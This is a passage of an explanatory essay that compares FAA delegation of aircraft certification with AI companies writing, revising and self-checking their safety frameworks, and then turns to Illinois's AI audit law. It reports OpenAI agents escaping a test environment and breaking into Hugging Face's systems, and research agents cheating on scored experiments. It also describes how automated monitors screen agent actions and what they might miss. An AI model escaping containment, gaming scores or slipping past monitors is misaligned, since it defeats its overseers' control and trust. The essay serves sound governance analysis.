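On 26 June 2026, the FAA also published a proposal to change some of the standards that airliner designs must meet. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, the proposal covers emergency exits, fire protection in lavatories, executive cabins and the controls for propellers and reverse thrust, and would bring several American rules closer to European ones. Comments were due on 25 August, but the agency extended the deadline on request, according to FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026).

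The proposal mainly aims to make certification more efficient by turning the special conditions, exemptions and judgements of equivalent safety that the FAA uses most often into ordinary rules. The FAA and the companies would then not have to repeat the work on each project. The FAA expects this to save time and money without reducing safety, which is plausible for cabin fittings that it has approved many times.

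The proposal could also affect delegation, although it concerns standards rather than who checks them. The FAA cannot delegate special conditions or judgements of equivalent safety. But once it turns one of them into a standard rule, checking a design against that rule becomes an ordinary finding of compliance, which the FAA may delegate to the manufacturer's employees.

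## AI companies that write and revise their own safety rules

Manufacturers have helped draft some of the FAA's rules, but the agency decides what the rules are. The companies that build the most capable AI models set their own safety rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. In these documents, known as safety frameworks, each company sets its own risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. Both companies have since revised theirs.

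### What a safety framework decides

A safety framework starts from the harms the company wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for models that could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research itself. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

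Suppose a company has trained a model that knows much more virology than its last one. The company's staff choose and run the tests, which might include written exams or an experiment in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. They then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold in the company's safety framework. If it has, the company builds the safeguards the framework calls for, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Other employees judge whether the filters work well enough, and executives decide whether to release the model.

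At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Company leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

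Outsiders have a small role. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. It must also get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information. When a company gives assessors more access, it can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

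In aviation terms, the AI company writes the regulation, presents evidence that it complies, judges that evidence, and issues the approval. An aircraft manufacturer with the same freedom could set the load a bracket must carry, test the bracket, accept the result, and lower the required load the following year.

### Authority that no regulator lent

Congress gave the FAA the power to certify aircraft, and the FAA delegated part of that power to Boeing. No American agency had the job of approving AI models when Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks. The companies took on that job themselves, and Anthropic calls its policy voluntary.

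"Delegation" is therefore the wrong word for this arrangement, because whoever delegates a power can set conditions on it and take it back. The FAA can reserve a finding for its own engineers, reject a candidate for Boeing's ODA unit or end the authorization. Nobody outside Anthropic has these powers over its Responsible Scaling Officer. When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing's final inspections, it sent its own inspectors to do them. A government that lost confidence in an AI company's tests would need the legal power to intervene and people who could run the tests.

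The difference also counts in the companies' favour. Each expansion of delegation in aviation moved checks out of a public agency, whereas the AI frameworks added commitments where companies had previously relied on their own discretion. Even a weakened framework may require more checking than any company had promised in 2022. With no older public standard, critics have to measure any decline against the company's earlier promises.

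Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic (2026) says that voluntary policies like its own helped to inform these laws. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the documents they use to meet these laws separate from their voluntary policies. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, it said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. A company can change those additional practices more freely than the ones the law requires.

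### Anthropic's first revisions

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the risks better.

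The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy tightened some rules and loosened others. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, and it expanded the use of internal criticism and outside experts. But a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only further evaluation. Anthropic also lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six, and replaced specific requirements, such as a sixfold safety buffer in its tests, with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold.

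The company said experience had shown that the three-month cycle forced teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them, and that new research kept making fixed methods obsolete. Its changelog does not mention any competitor or incident. The company's reasons are plausible, but it is harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken a general duty than that it has missed a numerical requirement.

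Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that doing so would add unnecessary complexity. In May, it stopped requiring its level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the control of a state. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model.

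Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards that same month. Under the promise it had dropped in March, it would have needed tests for level 4 ready by about then. It also narrowed the security standard just as it first had to meet it. Its argument about insiders may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing if made a year earlier.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's central promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. The policy now lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a more demanding set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone.

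Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse.

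Suppose three companies are close to building such a model and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. This is probably the most likely situation in a close race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls its strictest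 standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to face a situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", and no single event seems to have prompted the revision.

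Some people who had relied on the pledge felt misled. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had never said the commitments depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word. Anthropic now describes the old policy as a commitment to adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers did, which supports the critics' reading.

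In return, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. This was real work on a safeguard, but Anthropic chose the target, made the comparison and judged the result.

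### A threshold revised before it mattered

Anthropic released four more versions by July 2026. The April revisions were modest improvements. Anthropic made clear that it might pause even when its two promises did not apply, and it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

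Under the July version, at least 200 employees would see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. The July version also changed the threshold for automated AI research, which now matters more than any other threshold because the promises to delay depend on it.

Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. By "dramatically" it means about double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. In the company's example, progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in effective computing power each year, so doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

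In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. For example, if research would have slowed to half its earlier speed without the tools, and the tools kept it at that earlier speed, they would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

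The argument is sensible, but its timing matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Whether a finding like this crosses the threshold can now depend on a distinction Anthropic wrote four months earlier. Anthropic did act on part of its policy that month, shortly before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report.

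On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, and that no incident had prompted this. This voluntary delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it counts against the idea that the company simply abandoned restraint. But Anthropic's managers chose the delay themselves, and they can shorten the next one.

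### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months after Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic counts it as evidence that its example encouraged others. Both companies called their policies living documents. OpenAI's had four risk levels, from Low to Critical.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept only the High and Critical risk levels. One critic argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had given people a useful scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to replicate itself from the risks it tracked most closely to a list for further research, because the threat was not well enough understood. Anthropic had downgraded the same ability six months earlier.

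OpenAI said it revised the framework because stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases required tests that staff could run at scale, more companies were building frontier models, and the field had gained experience. It modelled its capability and safeguard reports on Anthropic's and drew on a framework from Meta when choosing which risks to track. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to models that might act against the company's intentions during internal use, but said that the framework committed OpenAI to little.

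Under the new rules, OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

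The 2025 framework listed no safeguards for a model that reached Critical, and required the company to halt further development until it had specified some. Specifying them became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

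On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named both the break-in and Astra as signs of growing risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023, and that the new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI also kept many research projects on Astra and cyberattacks on hold until they met a tougher security standard.

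Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards the model would need for release. OpenAI had decided what a Critical model required within 25 days of saying it might have one. It paused much of its work in the meantime, which is more than a rule that existed only on paper would have achieved, but it judged for itself when it had done enough to continue. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November.

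Outsiders cannot easily tell how well OpenAI was equipped to make these judgements. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In aviation, the inspector general could settle this kind of question by counting the staff in the FAA's Boeing office.

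### The case for flexible rules

Both companies argue that detailed rules written years ahead will be wrong. Anthropic says it found specific lists of future controls too rigid, and now prefers to state what a developer must argue about the risks from its models without prescribing how to argue it. The FAA has the same difficulty with new technology and handles it by writing special conditions itself. In AI, the company that wants to release the model adapts the rules.

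Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. The company argues that, in the meantime, pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

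This could be true of Anthropic, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. OpenAI's clause about competitors rests on similar reasoning. If every company's restraint depends on the others', one careless developer can release all of them from their promises.

Anthropic also says it could have kept its old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, which would have defeated their purpose. Admitting that it might not keep a promise was more honest than that. It is less clear that public goals will work as well as requirements did. Anthropic's main example of the old policy succeeding is its filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it built to comply with its own level 3 standard when it treated that standard as a condition for releasing a model.

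### Learning or erosion

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to AI companies and uses the 737 MAX as another of its three cases. It compares the competition from Airbus that pushed Boeing to modify an old design with the pressure AI companies face from each other and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Boeing enlarged MCAS step by step and judged each step acceptable, and each AI model that a company releases without a catastrophe similarly makes it easier to approve the next. The paper also compares FAA managers overruling their engineers with safety researchers leaving AI companies and complaining that products came first. Finally, AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's work.

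The last parallel is the weakest. Boeing worked under rules that the FAA had adopted, and the agency could still refuse approval. AI had little independent oversight to erode, as Barkett and colleagues recognize when they call its governance "embryonic". Anthropic also moved away from its pledge deliberately. It announced and explained the change publicly, much as Congress did when it told the FAA to delegate fully in 2018.

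The full evidence for this kind of decline exists only after a disaster, so the paper offers no proof that it is happening now. The revised frameworks and the resignations would also be expected in organizations that were learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are harder to trace than damage to a rubber seal, and AI companies talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. The paper also uses cases that ended in disaster, which can show how such a decline works but not how often it leads to disaster.

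They propose a partial test but did not carry it out. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds more precise or stricter. If standards are eroding, revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench provisions about competitors.

On this test, OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework in August 2026 looks most like learning, since it came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and days after the company's own alarming results. But the test also depends on what the new version contains. The old one required OpenAI to halt at Critical, so a rewrite could make the rules more realistic or just easier to satisfy. Anthropic's October 2024 revision also looks like learning, judging by the company's stated reasons, and the April 2026 changes strengthened outside review without any obvious competitive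 motive.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause looks more like erosion. The company named competition as a reason, the new wording is more permissive, and the remaining promises depend on what competitors do. The difficulty of measuring biological risk was new safety information and a good reason to change the thresholds, but it was a weaker reason to give up pausing, because the company had already adopted safeguards as a precaution when the evidence was unclear. OpenAI's 2025 revision is mixed, since it treats internal risks better but also includes the clause about competitors.

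Several revisions fit neither description, because they came when a rule was about to take effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to prepare the level 4 tests two months before it activated level 3, narrowed the level 3 security standard in the month that level was activated, and replaced the higher levels before reaching them. People often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to follow it, which is also when they have the most reason to want it changed. Similarly, when the review the FAA had promised in 1997 came due, its managers found another way to accept the design of the 737's rudder cables.

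Barkett and colleagues suggest coding successive versions of the frameworks and comparing them with a timeline of events. To keep the coding fair, researchers could have readers who don't know the dates rate each changed clause as stricter or looser. But the two companies had completed only nine revisions between them by November 2026. Anthropic issued five versions in 134 days that year, so almost any event would fall shortly before one of them. Some events could also support either a safety or a commercial explanation for a revision. For example, Astra's skill at cyberattacks was safety information for OpenAI and part of what made the model valuable.

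The greater obstacle is that the stated reasons for the revisions come from the companies. Boeing's internal minutes showed why its employees described MCAS on the 737 MAX as part of an older system, which nobody could have learned from the certification documents. Researchers who study the AI frameworks mostly have the published texts and the companies' explanations. These are enough to show that competition influenced Anthropic's decision on the pledge, because the company said so. For most of the other revisions, researchers would need to know what the staff who drafted the changes were told about upcoming releases, and whether anyone objected.

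## AI models that do part of the companies' own checking

The staff who apply these frameworks now use AI models for part of the work. At Anthropic, models write and review code, grade tests, monitor other models and run safety experiments. This is closer to delegation than a company writing its own rules is, because the company assigns tasks to systems it controls and can take the tasks back. But as the FAA's experience with Boeing showed, it can do so only if it still has people able to do the work.

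### Who reviews the models' work

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. People still review code there, but human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That gives the company a reason to have models review code too, much as the FAA's workload gave the agency a reason to use designees.

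Many safety tests need a grader because the model under test answers in free text. Petri, an open-source testing tool, uses one model to play a difficult user and another to score the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. They also used standard benchmarks, and before accepting each one they read about 25 of its test questions and 25 model answers themselves. Fixed rules or a model then did the grading.

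People see much less of the monitoring. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, running on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

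Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts. That rate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million, and the automated stages largely determine which ones.

OpenAI has said it will publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models, and it released the first six on 16 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. As reported, the pledge covers disclosure but not how much of the detection OpenAI will give to models. The company has also used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to help train a smaller one, Luna, and advertised that this saved its researchers weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the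 81-page system card, the company's safety report on the models, does not mention Sol's part in the training.

Safety experiments are the most ambitious of these tasks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that corrects safety failures in other models "with minimal human intervention". In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The team automated the work because there were too few researchers to pursue every promising idea.

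### Fixing failures that already have a test

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues, in an Anthropic fellowship programme, published the broadest test of this approach. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train it out of a small open model. Each agent repeatedly read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

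The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model began at 60 percent on a benchmark and reached 80 percent, the method had closed half of the gap to 100. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent (√(0.9 × 0.1)), compared with 50 percent under an ordinary average. They also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, so that a method could not succeed just by fitting the tests it had been trained against.

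On all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

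The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score or trying again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does show that agents can try far more ideas against a fixed score, at about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

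To guard against side effects, the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but they used too few test questions to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Every winning method passed this check, even though the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Models also did much of the checking in this study. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had to approve each method's code before an agent could use it. After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones, confirming cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). None of these became a reported result, although one reached the top three for its failure. The 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers say their agents were not trying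 hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This experiment is closer to what a company would want, since it uses today's model to help make the next one safe. But its result is harder to check, because the early version had already received some safety training and the scores come from an automated audit.

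### Research without an answer key

The agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. An agent running on Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

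They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments, though most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and settled for negative results, and each left more than half of its budget for model use unspent. The same problems appeared when the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

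The most useful evidence about checking comes from the models' reviews of the drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

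Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad. Their study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Ordinary peer review is not very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

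Together, the two studies suggest that models are much better at improving a known measure than at deciding what to measure. This matters for safety because the 737 MAX's worst flaw was a problem of choosing the right measure. A good automated checker would probably have caught a bracket that failed its load test, but to catch MCAS it would have had to question the FAA's own assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Chen and colleagues also warn that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark for agents to work on.

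### What the 26 percent counts

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. For example, a researcher testing whether a safety filter works in Swahili would direct each stage of the test at AL3. At AL4 she would ask the question and review the finished report.

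By this measure, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

The index resembles the FAA's delegated share, which was about 87 percent of the MAX's certification plans by November 2016. But the FAA's figure measured who judged whether a design complied, while Anthropic's measures who does the research, most of which involves building models. Claude could lead half of the research while people checked all of it, or lead a tenth while nobody checked any. The number of transcripts that reach a person is closer to the FAA's measure, and it suggests that people directly check far less than the index alone would indicate.

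The MAX figure also comes from a more independent source, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who has no commercial stake in the aircraft. For the index, Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Those records could overstate Claude's contribution, because a finished report may not show how often a researcher corrected it. They could also understate it, because staff may not write down routine uses. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of standard methods.

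Surveying staff would not necessarily be better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research, which relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such surveys. It also found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A regularly published index based on work records is an improvement, provided outsiders can check a sample of the ratings.

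### A share with no limit attached

Anthropic said that reporting figures like those in the index would mean "giving society an opportunity to decide how to use this information", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. It urged other developers to publish comparable figures. But if the 26 percent rose to 60, that alone would not require anyone to act. Similarly, the FAA's 1989 review said that delegation had reached its limit, but the agency had not tied any action to a particular share, and the number of designees kept growing.

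Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for automated research, but it depends on the pace of progress rather than on how much work Claude leads. Anthropic asked METR to assess that pace. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found in November that progress had roughly doubled, based on interviews with employees and internal data that the company gave it over about 11 weeks. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, and METR believed that much of the increase came from AI. Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

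The policy sets the threshold at roughly a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Because the threshold falls in the middle of such a wide range, applying it leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement.

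Outsiders cannot easily repeat METR's analysis, because Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

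### Coverage and independence

The best argument for using models as checkers is how much they can read. Spending ten seconds on each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would take about 17,000 people working full time. The FAA never had coverage close to what models could provide. One of its inspectors reviewed 9 of nearly 400 manufacturing staff in a year. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's argument that requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. People who must click "approve" thousands of times a day will probably stop reading what they are approving.

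Automated checkers also have the advantage that they don't depend on the company for promotion. When Boeing surveyed its representatives, more than a third perceived potential undue pressure. An AI company's managers still decide what a monitor blocks and how many cases go to people, though, so pressure to work faster could lead them to change its settings. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could also do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI. That would be valuable, but someone would still have to judge whether the changes were improvements.

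The main worry about staff is the need for that person. In a study of its own employees, Anthropic acknowledged that more capable AI raises questions about maintaining technical expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people still made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Expertise therefore remains useful, but people usually acquire it by doing the kind of work that Claude now does. The FAA's engineers had less chance to practise after they stopped approving test plans, and by 1993 Boeing was "educating" them.

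Managers could speed up this loss by reading too much into one of Chen and colleagues' results. On problems with a clear score, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But experts matter least on those problems. A company that cut its experts because of this result would lack them when it faced a failure that nobody had yet learned to measure.

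The other worry is that models may miss the same faults. Suppose that two checkers each miss one serious fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, one in ten still gets through, and the second check only makes people more confident. Using Claude Opus 4.8 both to produce methods and to review them brings a company closer to the second case. A model from another company might help, but the GPT-5.6 Sol run reproduced nearly all of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues had seen in Opus 4.8. A single run is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to assume that a rival's model would be an independent checker. People share assumptions too, as Boeing and the FAA did about how quickly pilots would react.

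Anthropic could measure how much its monitors miss. The simplest way would be for people to read some of the transcripts the monitors did not flag, but they would need to read a great many. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem, reading 50 random ones a week for a year would give about a 23 percent chance of finding any. It would be quicker to plant known faults among the transcripts and count how many the monitors flag. This would give a miss rate that outsiders could compare from year to year, but only for the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

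## Outside audits of AI companies in the laws and pledges of 2026

Until 2026, AI companies mostly decided which outsiders could examine their work and how closely. That year, several governments and some of the companies moved to change this. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests asking, for each arrangement, who appoints and pays the auditor, whom the auditor answers to, what the company must disclose, and whether a public body could do the audit itself.

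### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York already regulated these companies, but neither state's law has this requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Senator Edly-Allen, one of the Illinois law's backers, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law*), whereas Congress tightened the rules on Boeing only after two crashes.

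Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Anthropic and OpenAI both qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

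The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's own framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Each 737 MAX crash killed enough people to pass the Illinois threshold.

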